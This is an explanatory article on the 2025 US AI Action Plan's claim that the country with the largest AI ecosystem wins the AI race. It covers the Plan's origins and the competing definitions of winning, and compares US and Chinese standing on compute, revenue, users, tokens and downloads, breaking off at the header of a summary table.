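# The 2025 American AI Action Plan and the claim that the largest AI ecosystem wins the race

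## What the AI Action Plan says and where its race claim came from

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), usually called the AI Action Plan or the Plan, is the second Trump administration's main policy statement on artificial intelligence (AI). The White House released it on July 23, 2025, under the banner "Winning the Race". In fewer than thirty pages, it sets out more than 90 actions for federal agencies, on subjects including power lines, apprenticeships, chip exports and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It opens by claiming that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and that whichever country has the largest AI ecosystem will set the standards and gain the economic and military rewards.

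### Origins and authorship

On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Joe Biden's 2023 order on the safe development of AI. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an annotated copy of the federal AI statutes, lists the revocation. Three days later Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which appears in the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its one-sentence policy section makes it the aim of the United States "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump set this goal before the Plan's argument for it was written, and he gave three officials 180 days to write a plan for achieving it: the assistant for science and technology, the special advisor for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser. By July, Michael Kratsios,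 David Sacks and Marco Rubio held those posts, and all three signed the Plan's introduction.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in mid-April, wrote much of the plan, according to MeriTalk's *Dean Ball departs OSTP, returns to FAI*. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave after leaving in August, Ball said "I personally held the pen" for most of the process. By late April he had a draft about three quarters similar to the final text. Negotiation took the next two and a half months. Ball sent each agency only the passages that concerned it, which turned one review into twenty to forty parallel ones, and he used AI to rehearse the objections that officials were likely to raise. Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*, instead named Sacks and Sriram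 Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as the report's producers.

Ball called the Plan a "should" document with no "shalls". His office had no budget to hand out and no power to command other agencies. IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis from an association of privacy professionals, also classed the Plan as advice without the force of law. Three executive orders Trump signed on launch day do bind federal agencies. One concerns political bias in the AI the government buys, another speeds up permits for data centers, and the third promotes exports of American AI.

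Goldman watched the launch at the Andrew Mellon Auditorium in Washington, where it took the form of a live podcast called "Winning the AI Race". The All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, held the event with Hill and Valley, a group of legislators and technology investors. Vice President JD Vance spoke, as did the heads of the chip designers Nvidia and AMD. The White House then collected praise from the industry in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), where the chief executive of the software company Box commended the mission "to win the AI race" and the chip designer Arm welcomed the support for data centers and exports.

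The Plan has three pillars, divided into thirty short chapters that each give a paragraph or so of aims and a list of recommended actions. The first pillar, on innovation, is largely about removing rules that slow private companies; one proposal would steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws. This pillar also covers scientific data, retraining for workers, and the use of AI in government and the armed forces. The second, on infrastructure, proposes faster permits for data centers and chip factories, federal land to build them on, a stronger electricity grid, and programs to train more electricians and technicians. The third, on diplomacy and security, combines exports of American AI to allies with stricter enforcement of the controls that keep advanced chips from adversaries. Under this pillar, government scientists would also test how useful the most capable models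 are for cyberattacks or making weapons.

Federal agencies acted on several of these recommendations within months. AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* lists a call for proposals under a new AI export program in October 2025, an AI-for-science program named the Genesis Mission in November, and an executive order on a national framework for AI policy in December. In January 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) called Kratsios as the witness for a hearing on how Congress could help with the rest.

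### The technology in brief

Most systems now called AI are built on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. After trillions of fragments, the model can continue almost any text sensibly. Developers then train it further on examples and graded answers until it follows instructions, writes programs or carries out tasks for a user.

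All of this takes computing power, or compute. Training a leading model occupies many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Training compute rises with both the number of parameters and the amount of text, so doubling both roughly quadruples the compute needed. Using the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes further compute for every question. The chips sit in data centers, the largest of which draw as much electricity as a city. Scaling means improving a model by adding compute, data and parameters.

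The AI stack is the set of layers needed to deliver AI to a user. The Plan's chapter on exports includes hardware, models, software, applications and standards among these layers. A country's AI ecosystem is its stack together with the developers, companies and users, at home and abroad, who depend on it. The Plan does not define how to measure an ecosystem's size. Possible measures include chips in operation, revenue, users and countries supplied, and a country can be first on one of these and not on another.

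The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters, also called weights, private and sells access to the model over the internet, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes them so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. An open-source model, in the stricter use of the term, also comes with its training code and information about its data. Open weights matter to the race claim because they can spread without a sales contract. The White House wrote that open models have "geostrategic value" because they might become global standards in parts of business and in academic research. In FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide 'geostrategic value,' Trump AI plan says* (2025), the technology policy analyst Daniel Castro likewise argued that open releases speed up foreign adoption of American tools and standards. FedScoop also pointed out that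 the Plan does not encourage the federal government to use open models.

### The opening claim and its steps

The White House claims in the AI Action Plan that whichever country has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards for AI and "reap broad economic and military benefits". The introduction gives no argument or evidence for this. It moves on to the space race, which America won, and to the new materials, medicines and forms of art that it says AI will make possible. The reasoning that would support the claim has four steps, which are scattered across the later chapters.

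1. More compute gives better models. The chapter on export controls describes advanced compute as essential both to economic dynamism and to new military capabilities, and on that ground recommends denying it to adversaries.
2. Better models, together with exports, give a larger ecosystem. The United States leads in data centers, chip performance and models, and the White House wants to turn this lead into "an enduring global alliance" of countries that build on American technology. Countries that cannot buy American AI will turn to its rivals.
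3. The largest ecosystem sets the standards. Outside the opening claim this step has hardly any support in the text, apart from the remark about open models.
4. Standards bring economic and military benefit. The wording is loose here, because only an "and" joins the standards to the benefits. The benefits might flow from setting standards, or they might come straight from having a large ecosystem, in which case it would matter less whose standards the world used.

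Official restatements of the claim change its last step. The *AI Action Plan* page on the government's website refers to "economic and security benefits" where the Plan refers to "military" ones. A longer web summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, adds that "it is the uses of technology that create economic growth". That is a different route to prosperity, because a country whose hospitals and factories used AI well could grow richer without having the largest ecosystem or setting standards for others.

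The comparison with the space race is also incomplete. The space race ended with a Moon landing that everyone could watch, but the Plan names no such event for AI. Sacks has since described winning as the world running on American technology rather than China's, which defines winning by market share.

Critics often read the claim as winner-take-all, meaning that a small lead brings nearly the whole prize and the loser cannot recover. The Plan does not use that phrase, or the terms "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for AI that could match people at almost any intellectual task, and "scaling laws", the measured relationships between a model's performance and its compute. In places, the text does support the critics' reading. On its first page, Trump is quoted calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and the claim about "whoever" has the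 largest ecosystem implies that only one country can set the standards. Officials went further in their own remarks. Sacks told the launch audience that "the consequences of losing the race are unthinkable", and Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" in the announcement by the White House (2025).

Other passages fit the winner-take-all reading poorly. The White House wants the United States "and its allies" to win. In the chapter on security tests, it treats the dangers of today's American models as a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. An administration that expects its rivals to catch up that soon does not believe that a small lead decides the race permanently. The critics are right about the tone and the standards, but the Plan contains no claim that the runner-up loses everything.

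The introduction doesn't mention China either, although Good Morning America named it in the headline *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China* (2025). Later chapters describe China as a country that has built out its grid while American capacity stagnated, a source of models to examine for censorship, and an influence to counter in international bodies.

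### Scaling, adoption and new paradigms

The Plan's construction program would make little sense unless compute mattered a great deal, though the Plan never argues that larger LLMs will keep improving. The infrastructure pillar starts from the premise that AI requires "vastly greater energy generation than we have today", and the introduction sums up the remedy as "Build, Baby, Build!" Under the recommendations, agencies would exempt many data centers from detailed environmental review and consider a nationwide water permit for them. Grid operators would keep old power plants running longer while new geothermal and nuclear sources come into service. The chip chapters call for bringing manufacturing back to the United States and extending export controls from complete chipmaking machines to their sub-systems.

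This program depends less on scaling than it may seem to, because data centers handle users' requests as well as training runs. A week after the launch, in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), an event at a Washington think tank, Kratsios said that the country needed electricity and data centers for both "inference and training". If larger training runs stopped yielding better models, answering a billion people's questions with the existing ones would still require chips and power. The first step of the chain would be in doubt, but much of the construction would still be useful.

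Two chapters of the Plan suggest that the race is not only about compute. In the chapter on adoption, the White House says the bottleneck today is "the limited and slow adoption of AI", especially in large, established organizations, and not necessarily a lack of models or tools. Its main example is health care. It attributes the slow adoption to distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk, none of which a larger data center would fix. The Plan recommends test sites where companies can try AI tools under a regulator's supervision, and studies of how much AI raises productivity in realistic work. It also asks the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to regularly compare how far American, rival and adversary security services have adopted AI.

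The other chapter, on the science of AI, is a few lines long. The White House wrote that LLMs were a paradigm shift and that future breakthroughs "may similarly transform what is possible with AI". The Plan therefore recommends research into entirely new approaches. This matters for the race claim because a lead built on chips suited to today's LLMs might not carry over to whatever succeeds them. The Plan makes only one recommendation to prepare for that possibility, while it devotes whole chapters to power, permits and chips.

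### The race story before the Plan

Americans were describing AI as a race with China long before the July 2025 Action Plan. The fullest account of how the idea spread is *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer that draws on a forthcoming research paper. It traces the fear of losing to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored magazine article. In 2018 Facebook head Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate that restrictions on American companies would make them fall behind Chinese ones.

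The government took up the theme through the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Its 2021 report called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines used to make them. After ChatGPT appeared the following month, some officials came to fear that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to reach it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals for good.

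That fear shaped the most urgent versions of the story. In the 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the free world's survival was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of compute and power. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program to reach AGI modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI had already made the comparison in 2017, when he told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

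The day Trump revoked Biden's order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Sacks took it as proof that the race was "very competitive" and that Trump had been right to lift Biden's rules. The next day Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that America must win the "AI War". In February Vance made the same argument at a summit in Paris, where he criticized European regulation. In the Plan's introduction, the White House quotes his warning from that speech that heavy regulation would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations".

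The Plan's race claim has a second source, which has little to do with AGI. At the CSIS event, Kratsios traced the idea of exporting a complete American stack to Trump's first term, when he traveled the world trying to persuade ministers to remove equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Many refused. He thought Western equipment was better, but that nobody had assembled it into a package that a government could easily buy and finance. Kratsios expects the same problem to be worse with AI, because governments will feed tax, health and other records into the models that serve their citizens, and a country whose services run on an adversary's models will depend on that adversary. This concern about suppliers and customers would remain even if AGI never came, and it explains why the Plan's opening claim is about the size of an ecosystem rather than who builds AGI first.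 Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction".

### Industry's part in the story

Transformer mainly argues that technology companies promoted the idea of an AI race because they stood to gain from it. Palantir and Scale AI told Washington that China was pulling ahead in military AI, and both won defense contracts in the same period, Palantir's worth up to $10 billion and Scale's worth $249 million. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, would let China take the lead. Aschenbrenner later started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centers and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. Several of the officials behind the Plan also had ties to technology companies. Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, and Sacks had invested in Palantir and Meta.

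The consultation on the Plan is a more direct test of the companies' influence, because both the requests and the result are public. It drew about 10,000 comments. OpenAI's comment mentions China more than 30 times and, according to Transformer, brings it into every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on the material used to train models. IAPP compared the finished Plan with the 755 comments that came from organizations. Many of them had asked for more power for data centers, more training in AI skills and closer work between government and business, and the White House granted all three. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented were worried about copyright, while OpenAI wanted looser restrictions, but the Plan does not mention it. Trump did side with the developers in his launch speech. The Plan also leaves out a national privacy law and safeguards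 for high-risk uses, which organizations had often requested. The White House went further than the comments did on chip manufacturing, export controls and military AI.

This record suggests that the administration gave the industry much of what it wanted but also had its own priorities, including security. It does not suggest that companies dictated the text, and they disagreed about what winning required. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued that the United States should keep advanced chips from China. Nvidia, which sells such chips, called the controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both companies invoked the race to support opposite policies, so the idea is useful to many interests and no single one can account for it.

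Many advocates of the race claim also believe it. Transformer grants that some are sincere and have legitimate concerns, and the history supports this. China's 2017 plan was a state document with a stated goal of leadership. Kratsios's worry about dependence on foreign suppliers goes back to a dispute over telephone networks that had nothing to do with the profits of AI companies. A person can sincerely believe the claim and have a financial interest in it, as Aschenbrenner may, but neither settles whether the largest ecosystem sets the standards. Transformer also has a stake, which it discloses. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks that also funded some of the think tanks behind Biden's chip controls.

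Ball has offered an explanation that involves neither profit nor fear. In a podcast recorded on his last day in government, Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball (2025), in *Scaling Laws*, discussed the divisions over AI on the American right, between libertarian technologists, opponents of the large technology companies and parents worried about their children. Ball said that people fall back on "China, China, China" when they "can't agree on anything else", and that politicians would eventually need a better argument. Democrats had done the same, he added. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer much the same about Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". When the podcast's hosts asked for the Plan's thesis in a sentence, Ball said that American institutions could adapt to AI by taking sensible steps now, without waiting for a big new law, and that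 the country could lead the world. He did not mention China or a race. In July 2026, according to Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?*, he was due to join OpenAI to lead a team on policy for the most advanced models.

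## What would count as winning, and who is ahead on each measure

The Plan doesn't define winning or specify how to measure an ecosystem's size. In speeches and interviews, its promoters have usually used market share as the measure. Many people outside the White House instead define winning as building AGI before China does. The definition matters because the United States leads by a wide margin on some measures of its AI ecosystem and trails China on others.

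### Rival definitions

Sacks gave the best-known definition of winning six weeks before the Plan appeared. MeriTalk reported that he told an Amazon cloud conference in Washington on June 10, 2025, that the country had to out-innovate its competitors, build the most infrastructure and develop the largest ecosystem. He said America would have won if its technology made up "say, 80 percent of global compute" five years later. CIO Dive reported that in the same talk he described losing as Huawei being "everywhere" and having 80% of the market.

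Sacks's test changed as he repeated it. In Pittsburgh five weeks later, he spoke of American companies holding 80% of the AI market, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* (2025). *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by the security analysts Kahl and Mitre, quotes another version, in which 80% of the world uses the American stack. These are shares of different things: computing power, sales, and people or countries. A hospital in India that runs a Chinese model on Nvidia chips would count toward the American share of compute and the Chinese share of models. Sacks also did not say who would win in the wide range between victory and defeat, for example if America held 55% and China 40%.

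Krishnan, by then the White House's senior policy advisor for AI, defined winning by saying "the metric is market share". In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, he said America wins if most of the world uses its chips, models and applications. He suggested counting tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, as one way to measure this. Axios called the idea aspirational, since nobody has a full count of the tokens that Chinese systems process.

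The goal of increasing market share can also support opposite policies, depending on the layer of the stack. At the same Axios event, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that selling American chips to China defeats the purpose, because the chips help Chinese companies improve their models. Krishnan answered that the sales take revenue away from Huawei. Both can be right, because when Nvidia sells a chip to a Chinese developer, America's share of the chip market goes up and its share of the model market may later go down. An official who wants to maximize market share therefore has to decide which market to prioritize.

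For people who define winning as reaching AGI first, the size of a country's AI ecosystem is not central. They believe the first country to get there would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive and Asia Society fellow, disagrees, but his *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes this as the dominant view in Washington's AI policy circles. On this view, a country could supply 80% of the world's customers and still lose to a rival whose researchers were slightly ahead.

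### What makes a contest winner-take-all

A contest is winner-take-all when the prize can't be divided, a finish line settles who gets it, and the loser has no way to recover. A patent race comes close, because the first inventor to file gets the patent, and a rival who finishes the same invention a week later gets nothing for about twenty years. An election for a single seat also has a finish line and a prize that can't be divided, but the loser can run again.

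In a contest for market share, several sellers can divide the market, trading never stops, and a company that loses customers this year can win them back next year. A small lead is therefore worth less than it would be in a winner-take-all contest. Suppose the whole prize is worth 100. In a winner-take-all contest, moving from just behind to just ahead is worth 100, and widening the lead after that is worth nothing. In a market where benefits rise in proportion to share, moving from 49% to 51% is worth 2, and so is moving from 79% to 81%. A government that believes the winner takes all has reason to accept almost any expense or risk to get ahead. If it believes benefits are proportional to share, it would weigh each point of share against the expense and risk of gaining it, as it would in any other industry.

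Sacks's test measures market share, but its 80% threshold and June 2030 date make it sound like a finish line. Customers could still switch suppliers after that date. A market can come to resemble a winner-take-all contest if switching is difficult, but an 80% share would not establish that it is.

Graylin sorts AI competition into four kinds. In a simple race, whoever reaches a benchmark first wins. In an arms race, each side relies on secrecy and on denying technology to the other. An innovation race has many rounds and many winners, and a platform race never ends because adoption decides it. He thinks the United States is concentrating on the simple race and the arms race while China competes increasingly in the other two. That is a fair description of Americans who want to reach AGI first and use export controls to hold others back. It fits Sacks and Krishnan less well, since they announced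 the goal of a world that runs on American technology, which would mean winning a platform race.

### The finish-line critique

The most common objection to the race claim is that AI has no finish line. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, published in Lawfare, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that a country can lead in military AI for a while but cannot finish the race. To turn a temporary lead into a lasting victory, it would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation until it submitted. The professors write that if officials have that in mind, they should say so and let the public debate it.

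They also argue that a leader's progress helps its followers advance. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own version, R1, four months later. If they are right, some of what a country spends on getting ahead also helps its rivals.

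In *Beyond the Space Race*, an essay for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, Scott argues that AGI would make a poor equivalent of the Moon landing. The term has no agreed definition, and Scott expects AGI to be "more of a gradual realization than a definitive milestone". If he is right, people who define winning as reaching AGI first could not be sure when anyone had won.

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, made a related objection in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*. He wrote that the government was treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor", and called this premise misleading. He argued that the United States and China "are not converging on the same path to AI leadership" (quoted from QOSHE's January 2026 repost of the article), which would mean that they cannot be ranked by who reaches a shared goal first.

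The technology writer Dan Wang doubts that being first would matter much, even if the United States and China were pursuing the same goal. Chinese developers are behind, but not by years, so they would probably follow soon after an American breakthrough, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes Wang's proposal that the two countries try to "win the AI future" instead. For America, that would mean building more power plants, reviving manufacturing and getting companies and workers to use AI.

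In the Lowy Institute article, Sam Roggeveen noted that the history of the atomic bomb supports both sides of the debate over whether AI is a race. It is unclear how much being second or even fourth to get the bomb mattered during the Cold War. In the Second World War the order mattered enormously, because the war would have turned out differently if Germany or Japan had built the bomb first. Roggeveen concluded that AI is a race only if it will be a greater weapon than the bomb and if America and China are already in a struggle for survival. This framing is more useful than asking whether a finish line exists, because people can argue about both conditions with evidence.

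The critique applies most strongly to the AGI definition and to the Plan's own comparison with the Moon landing. It applies less to Sacks and Krishnan, who defined winning as a share of a market that will keep operating. But they still speak of having "won" or "lost", and those words are too final to describe market share.

### Five races instead of one

In another essay, *The Real AI Race* in Foreign Affairs, Kahl and Jim Mitre divide the AI race into five. Their summary of the essay gives the United States a narrow lead in the race to innovate, by which they mean the sprint for AGI, and a much weaker position in the other four.

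In the race to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies, American procurement is slow, while China's government requires its companies to help turn commercial technology into military capability. In the race to use AI throughout the economy, American companies excel at software, but China installs the most industrial robots and has "dark factories" that run around the clock without workers. Another race is to supply the infrastructure on which other countries' AI runs, and Kahl and Mitre place Sacks's 80% test here. They worry that American investors prefer rich countries and leave much of Africa, Asia and Latin America to Chinese suppliers, whose cheaper systems are good enough. The last is a race to the bottom on safety, which both countries should try to avoid.

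This scheme explains how America could build the best models and still lose influence, which a single ranking would hide. It is harder to use as a scorecard because Kahl and Mitre do not propose a number for any of the five, or a way to decide how much a lead in one makes up for falling behind in another.

### Whether a leader can last without a finish line

Defenders of the race claim can reply that a contest could still have a lasting leader even if it never ends. Krishnan came close to this argument at a Politico conference in September 2025. He said the administration saw "an insurmountable lead" for America if it built enough, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025). As an example of the scale, he cited Elon Musk's plan to run a million of Nvidia's newest chips at a single company.

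The best examples supporting the reply come from two of its opponents, Arbel and Tokson. They acknowledge that the leaders in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits on chips, have stayed ahead for decades. Nobody crossed a finish line in either field. But they argue that those leads depend on factories, enormous investment and skills that engineers find hard to write down, whereas AI advances spread through published papers, public access to models and the hiring of rivals' researchers.

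That answer is persuasive about models but less so about ecosystems, which also include chips, data centers and power plants that a rival cannot copy by reading a paper. The two professors themselves suggest that a sustainable lead may come from chip design, lithography, data centers and electricity. The defenders therefore have a reasonable case for a lasting lead in the lower layers of the stack, where most of the Plan's construction and export measures apply, and a weaker one for models.

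AI that improves itself could also produce a lasting lead, but Arbel and Tokson argue that this would happen only if the returns were exponential. Suppose two countries' systems each get 10% better every month, and one country starts six months earlier. The leader's system will always be about 1.8 times as good as the follower's. If each system instead gains a fixed amount a month, the ratio shrinks toward one, and after a few years the head start makes little difference. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the eventual limits, and point out that in 2024 China added more generating capacity than the entire American grid has.

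### Computing power

Sacks put his original test in terms of compute, the part of an ecosystem that researchers can count most reliably because only a few companies design advanced AI chips. The research group Epoch AI worked out where the chips went from customs records and Chinese production data. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. When Sacks set his test, a separate Epoch AI count that covered only large clusters of chips put about three quarters of the world's total in the United States and 15% in China.

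The gap is wider when measured by who owns the compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, and Epoch AI found that their share had been falling. This figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by then, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The AI Index (Stanford HAI, 2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100 equivalents, so the median would raise the Chinese share to about 9%.

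Sacks, however, spoke of American technology, which suggests counting by who designed the chips. Stanford HAI attributes over 60% of the world's AI compute to Nvidia and much of the rest to Google and Amazon. Huawei's share is small but growing. It must be below the roughly 5% that Chinese buyers own, because that figure also includes the Nvidia and AMD chips they bought legally. American designs therefore account for more than 90% of the compute that Epoch tracks. Read literally, the 80% test was already met when Sacks proposed it, so his goal amounts to keeping that lead. The chips are American only in design, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the leading ones.

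China is unlikely to close this gap quickly. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) puts China's investment in its AI buildout at 15–20% of the American level, even with Chinese spending set to double this year to about $139 billion. That share is only slightly higher than China's current share in compute, where its stock is about 14% of America's. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

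Epoch's ownership data cover only five chip designers and leave out smaller Chinese ones. Counts by location assign chips to the country where they are installed, even when a company in another country rents them. Both kinds of count indicate how much AI a country could run, but they don't measure how many people depend on that AI.

### Revenue and users

The United States is ahead on revenue, which shows what customers will pay for. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) gives Rhodium's estimates, which scale up each company's recent monthly sales to a full year. Anthropic takes in $65 billion and OpenAI $40 billion. The six leading Chinese developers together take in about $10.5 billion, led by ByteDance with $4 billion and Alibaba with $2.4 billion. Epoch's study gives mostly the same figures but puts DeepSeek at $1 billion, twice Rhodium's estimate.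 On either estimate, the six Chinese companies take in about a tenth as much as the two American ones.

The companies do not all count revenue the same way. Epoch AI has pointed out that when a customer buys a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. This makes Anthropic's total look larger by comparison. Even if Anthropic's total were halved, the two American companies would still have more than six times the Chinese total. The comparison also omits Google and Microsoft on the American side and, on the Chinese side, most of what ByteDance and Alibaba earn indirectly from AI through advertising and other products.

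A bigger problem is that a developer's revenue understates how widely its open-weight models have spread, since anyone can sell access to them. Zhang (张) gives an example in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, a Chinese news report on the Epoch study. On August 26, 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.3 Flash and put the model on sale on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models through one connection. Within three weeks, 26 other companies were selling access to the model there, eight of them for less than Z.ai charged. Z.ai's share of the model's traffic fell from 88% to 22%, even as total use of the model grew by 17%. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. Chinese developers' revenue is thus low partly because their models have spread so widely.

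User counts give a narrower American lead. Zhang cites about 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT, compared with monthly figures of 380 million for ByteDance's Doubao, 170 million for Alibaba's Qwen and 130 million for DeepSeek. Monthly counts include people who open an app only once or twice, so the comparison overstates the Chinese apps' use relative to ChatGPT's. Adding the three Chinese figures together would also count many people more than once. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, while the Chinese figures come from QuestMobile, a firm that tracks the Chinese market. The most useful measure for testing the Plan's claim would be the number of users in countries where people can choose between American and Chinese apps, which these totals do not show separately.

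The users also bring in different amounts of money. About 5% of ChatGPT's users paid in 2025, close to the 6% who paid for the Chinese company MiniMax's apps. But ChatGPT's standard subscription costs $20 a month, while Z.ai charges 79 yuan, or about $12, for its chatbot's premium plan.

### Tokens on OpenRouter

Krishnan suggested counting tokens, which is possible on OpenRouter because the site publishes weekly totals. China is well ahead there. Developers used 210 trillion tokens through the site in the week that ended on November 22, 2026. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported 111 trillion for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American ones, but those totals appear to cover only the nine most popular models and leave about 80 trillion tokens unassigned. The Chinese share was therefore at least 53%, and the American share was between 9%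 and 47%.

China's lead is recent. A year earlier, OpenRouter handled only about 7 trillion tokens a week, and just one of its top nine models was Chinese. American companies did much of the switching. Chinese models accounted for roughly 60% of the tokens that US companies used on the site in July 2026, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). One estimate put their share below 10% a year earlier.

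American models lead by money spent. The brokerage CLSA estimated that Chinese models had about 65% of the tokens on OpenRouter in September but only 30% of the spending, because they cost about 80% less than American ones (reported in the Chinese financial news service 智通财经's *里昂：中国AI模型占token用量份额升至约65%*, 2026). Analysis cited by Fortune (2026) gave Anthropic about 12% of the tokens and roughly half of the spending, so customers paid on average about seven times as much per token for Anthropic's models as for everyone else's. Token counts treat a token used to sort emails the same as one used to find a flaw in a bank's software, although customers value them very differently.

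OpenRouter also has a small share of the market. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates its annualized revenue in July 2026 at $140 million. The company takes a fee of about 5% of customer spending, according to Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth*. If all its revenue comes from that fee, customers spend about $2.8 billion a year through the site. Epoch cites an estimate of $175 billion for the whole generative AI industry in June, which would make OpenRouter's share less than 2%.

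OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they are developers who want to switch quickly to the cheapest model without rewriting their programs. The data exclude chatbot apps, models that companies run on their own machines, and everything that customers buy directly from a developer or through a large cloud platform. Most of what OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance sell falls in those categories. The OpenRouter data are good evidence that Chinese models can win customers who compare prices, including American customers, but weak evidence of who leads overall.

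### Downloads and adoption

Developers share open-weight models on Hugging Face, and download counts there are the usual measure of the models' spread. BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead*, citing Stanford HAI, reports that Chinese models had 17.1% of downloads from August 2024 to August 2025 and American models had 15.8%. The lead is small, the data are more than a year old, and about two thirds of downloads went to neither country's models. Newer figures from Graylin put Alibaba's Qwen family at over 700 million downloads and more than 180,000 modified versions.

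Hugging Face download counts don't measure how many people use a model. An automated system may download the same file thousands of times, while a company may download it once and then serve millions of people. The counts also exclude the strongest American models, because their developers keep the weights private. Hugging Face data can therefore show which country leads in open models, but not which leads in AI. The 180,000 modified versions of Qwen are better evidence for the Plan's claim than the downloads, because developers who build on a model have more reason to stay with it than those who try it once.

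The Plan calls slow adoption the bottleneck, but adoption has the poorest data of any measure. Surveys in different countries use different questions, and a company can truthfully answer "yes" whether it pays for a few chatbot accounts or has rebuilt its factories around AI. Most of the evidence for a Chinese lead concerns machinery. Graylin reports that China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots, and Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, describes a survey that was favorable to Chinese companies' use of AI in the physical world. Robot counts partly reflect the size of China's manufacturing sector, and many factory robots repeat fixed movements without any AI. The counts also do not show whether Chinese offices, hospitals or schools use AI more than American ones do.

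### How the leader changes with the measure

America leads on measures of money and scarce hardware, while China leads on measures of how much people use low-priced models and copy free ones. The two ecosystems overlap, although the Plan refers to "the largest AI ecosystem" as if each country had a separate one. Graylin notes that most Chinese models are designed to run on Nvidia chips, and that the American software company Cursor built a coding model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. When an American startup runs DeepSeek on rented Nvidia hardware, it adds to China's share of tokens and pays American suppliers for the computing.

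The table applies Sacks's 80% threshold to each measure. Where a source gives only the Chinese share, the table shows the highest the American share could be.

| Measure | United States | China | Ahead | Does America have 80%? | Source |
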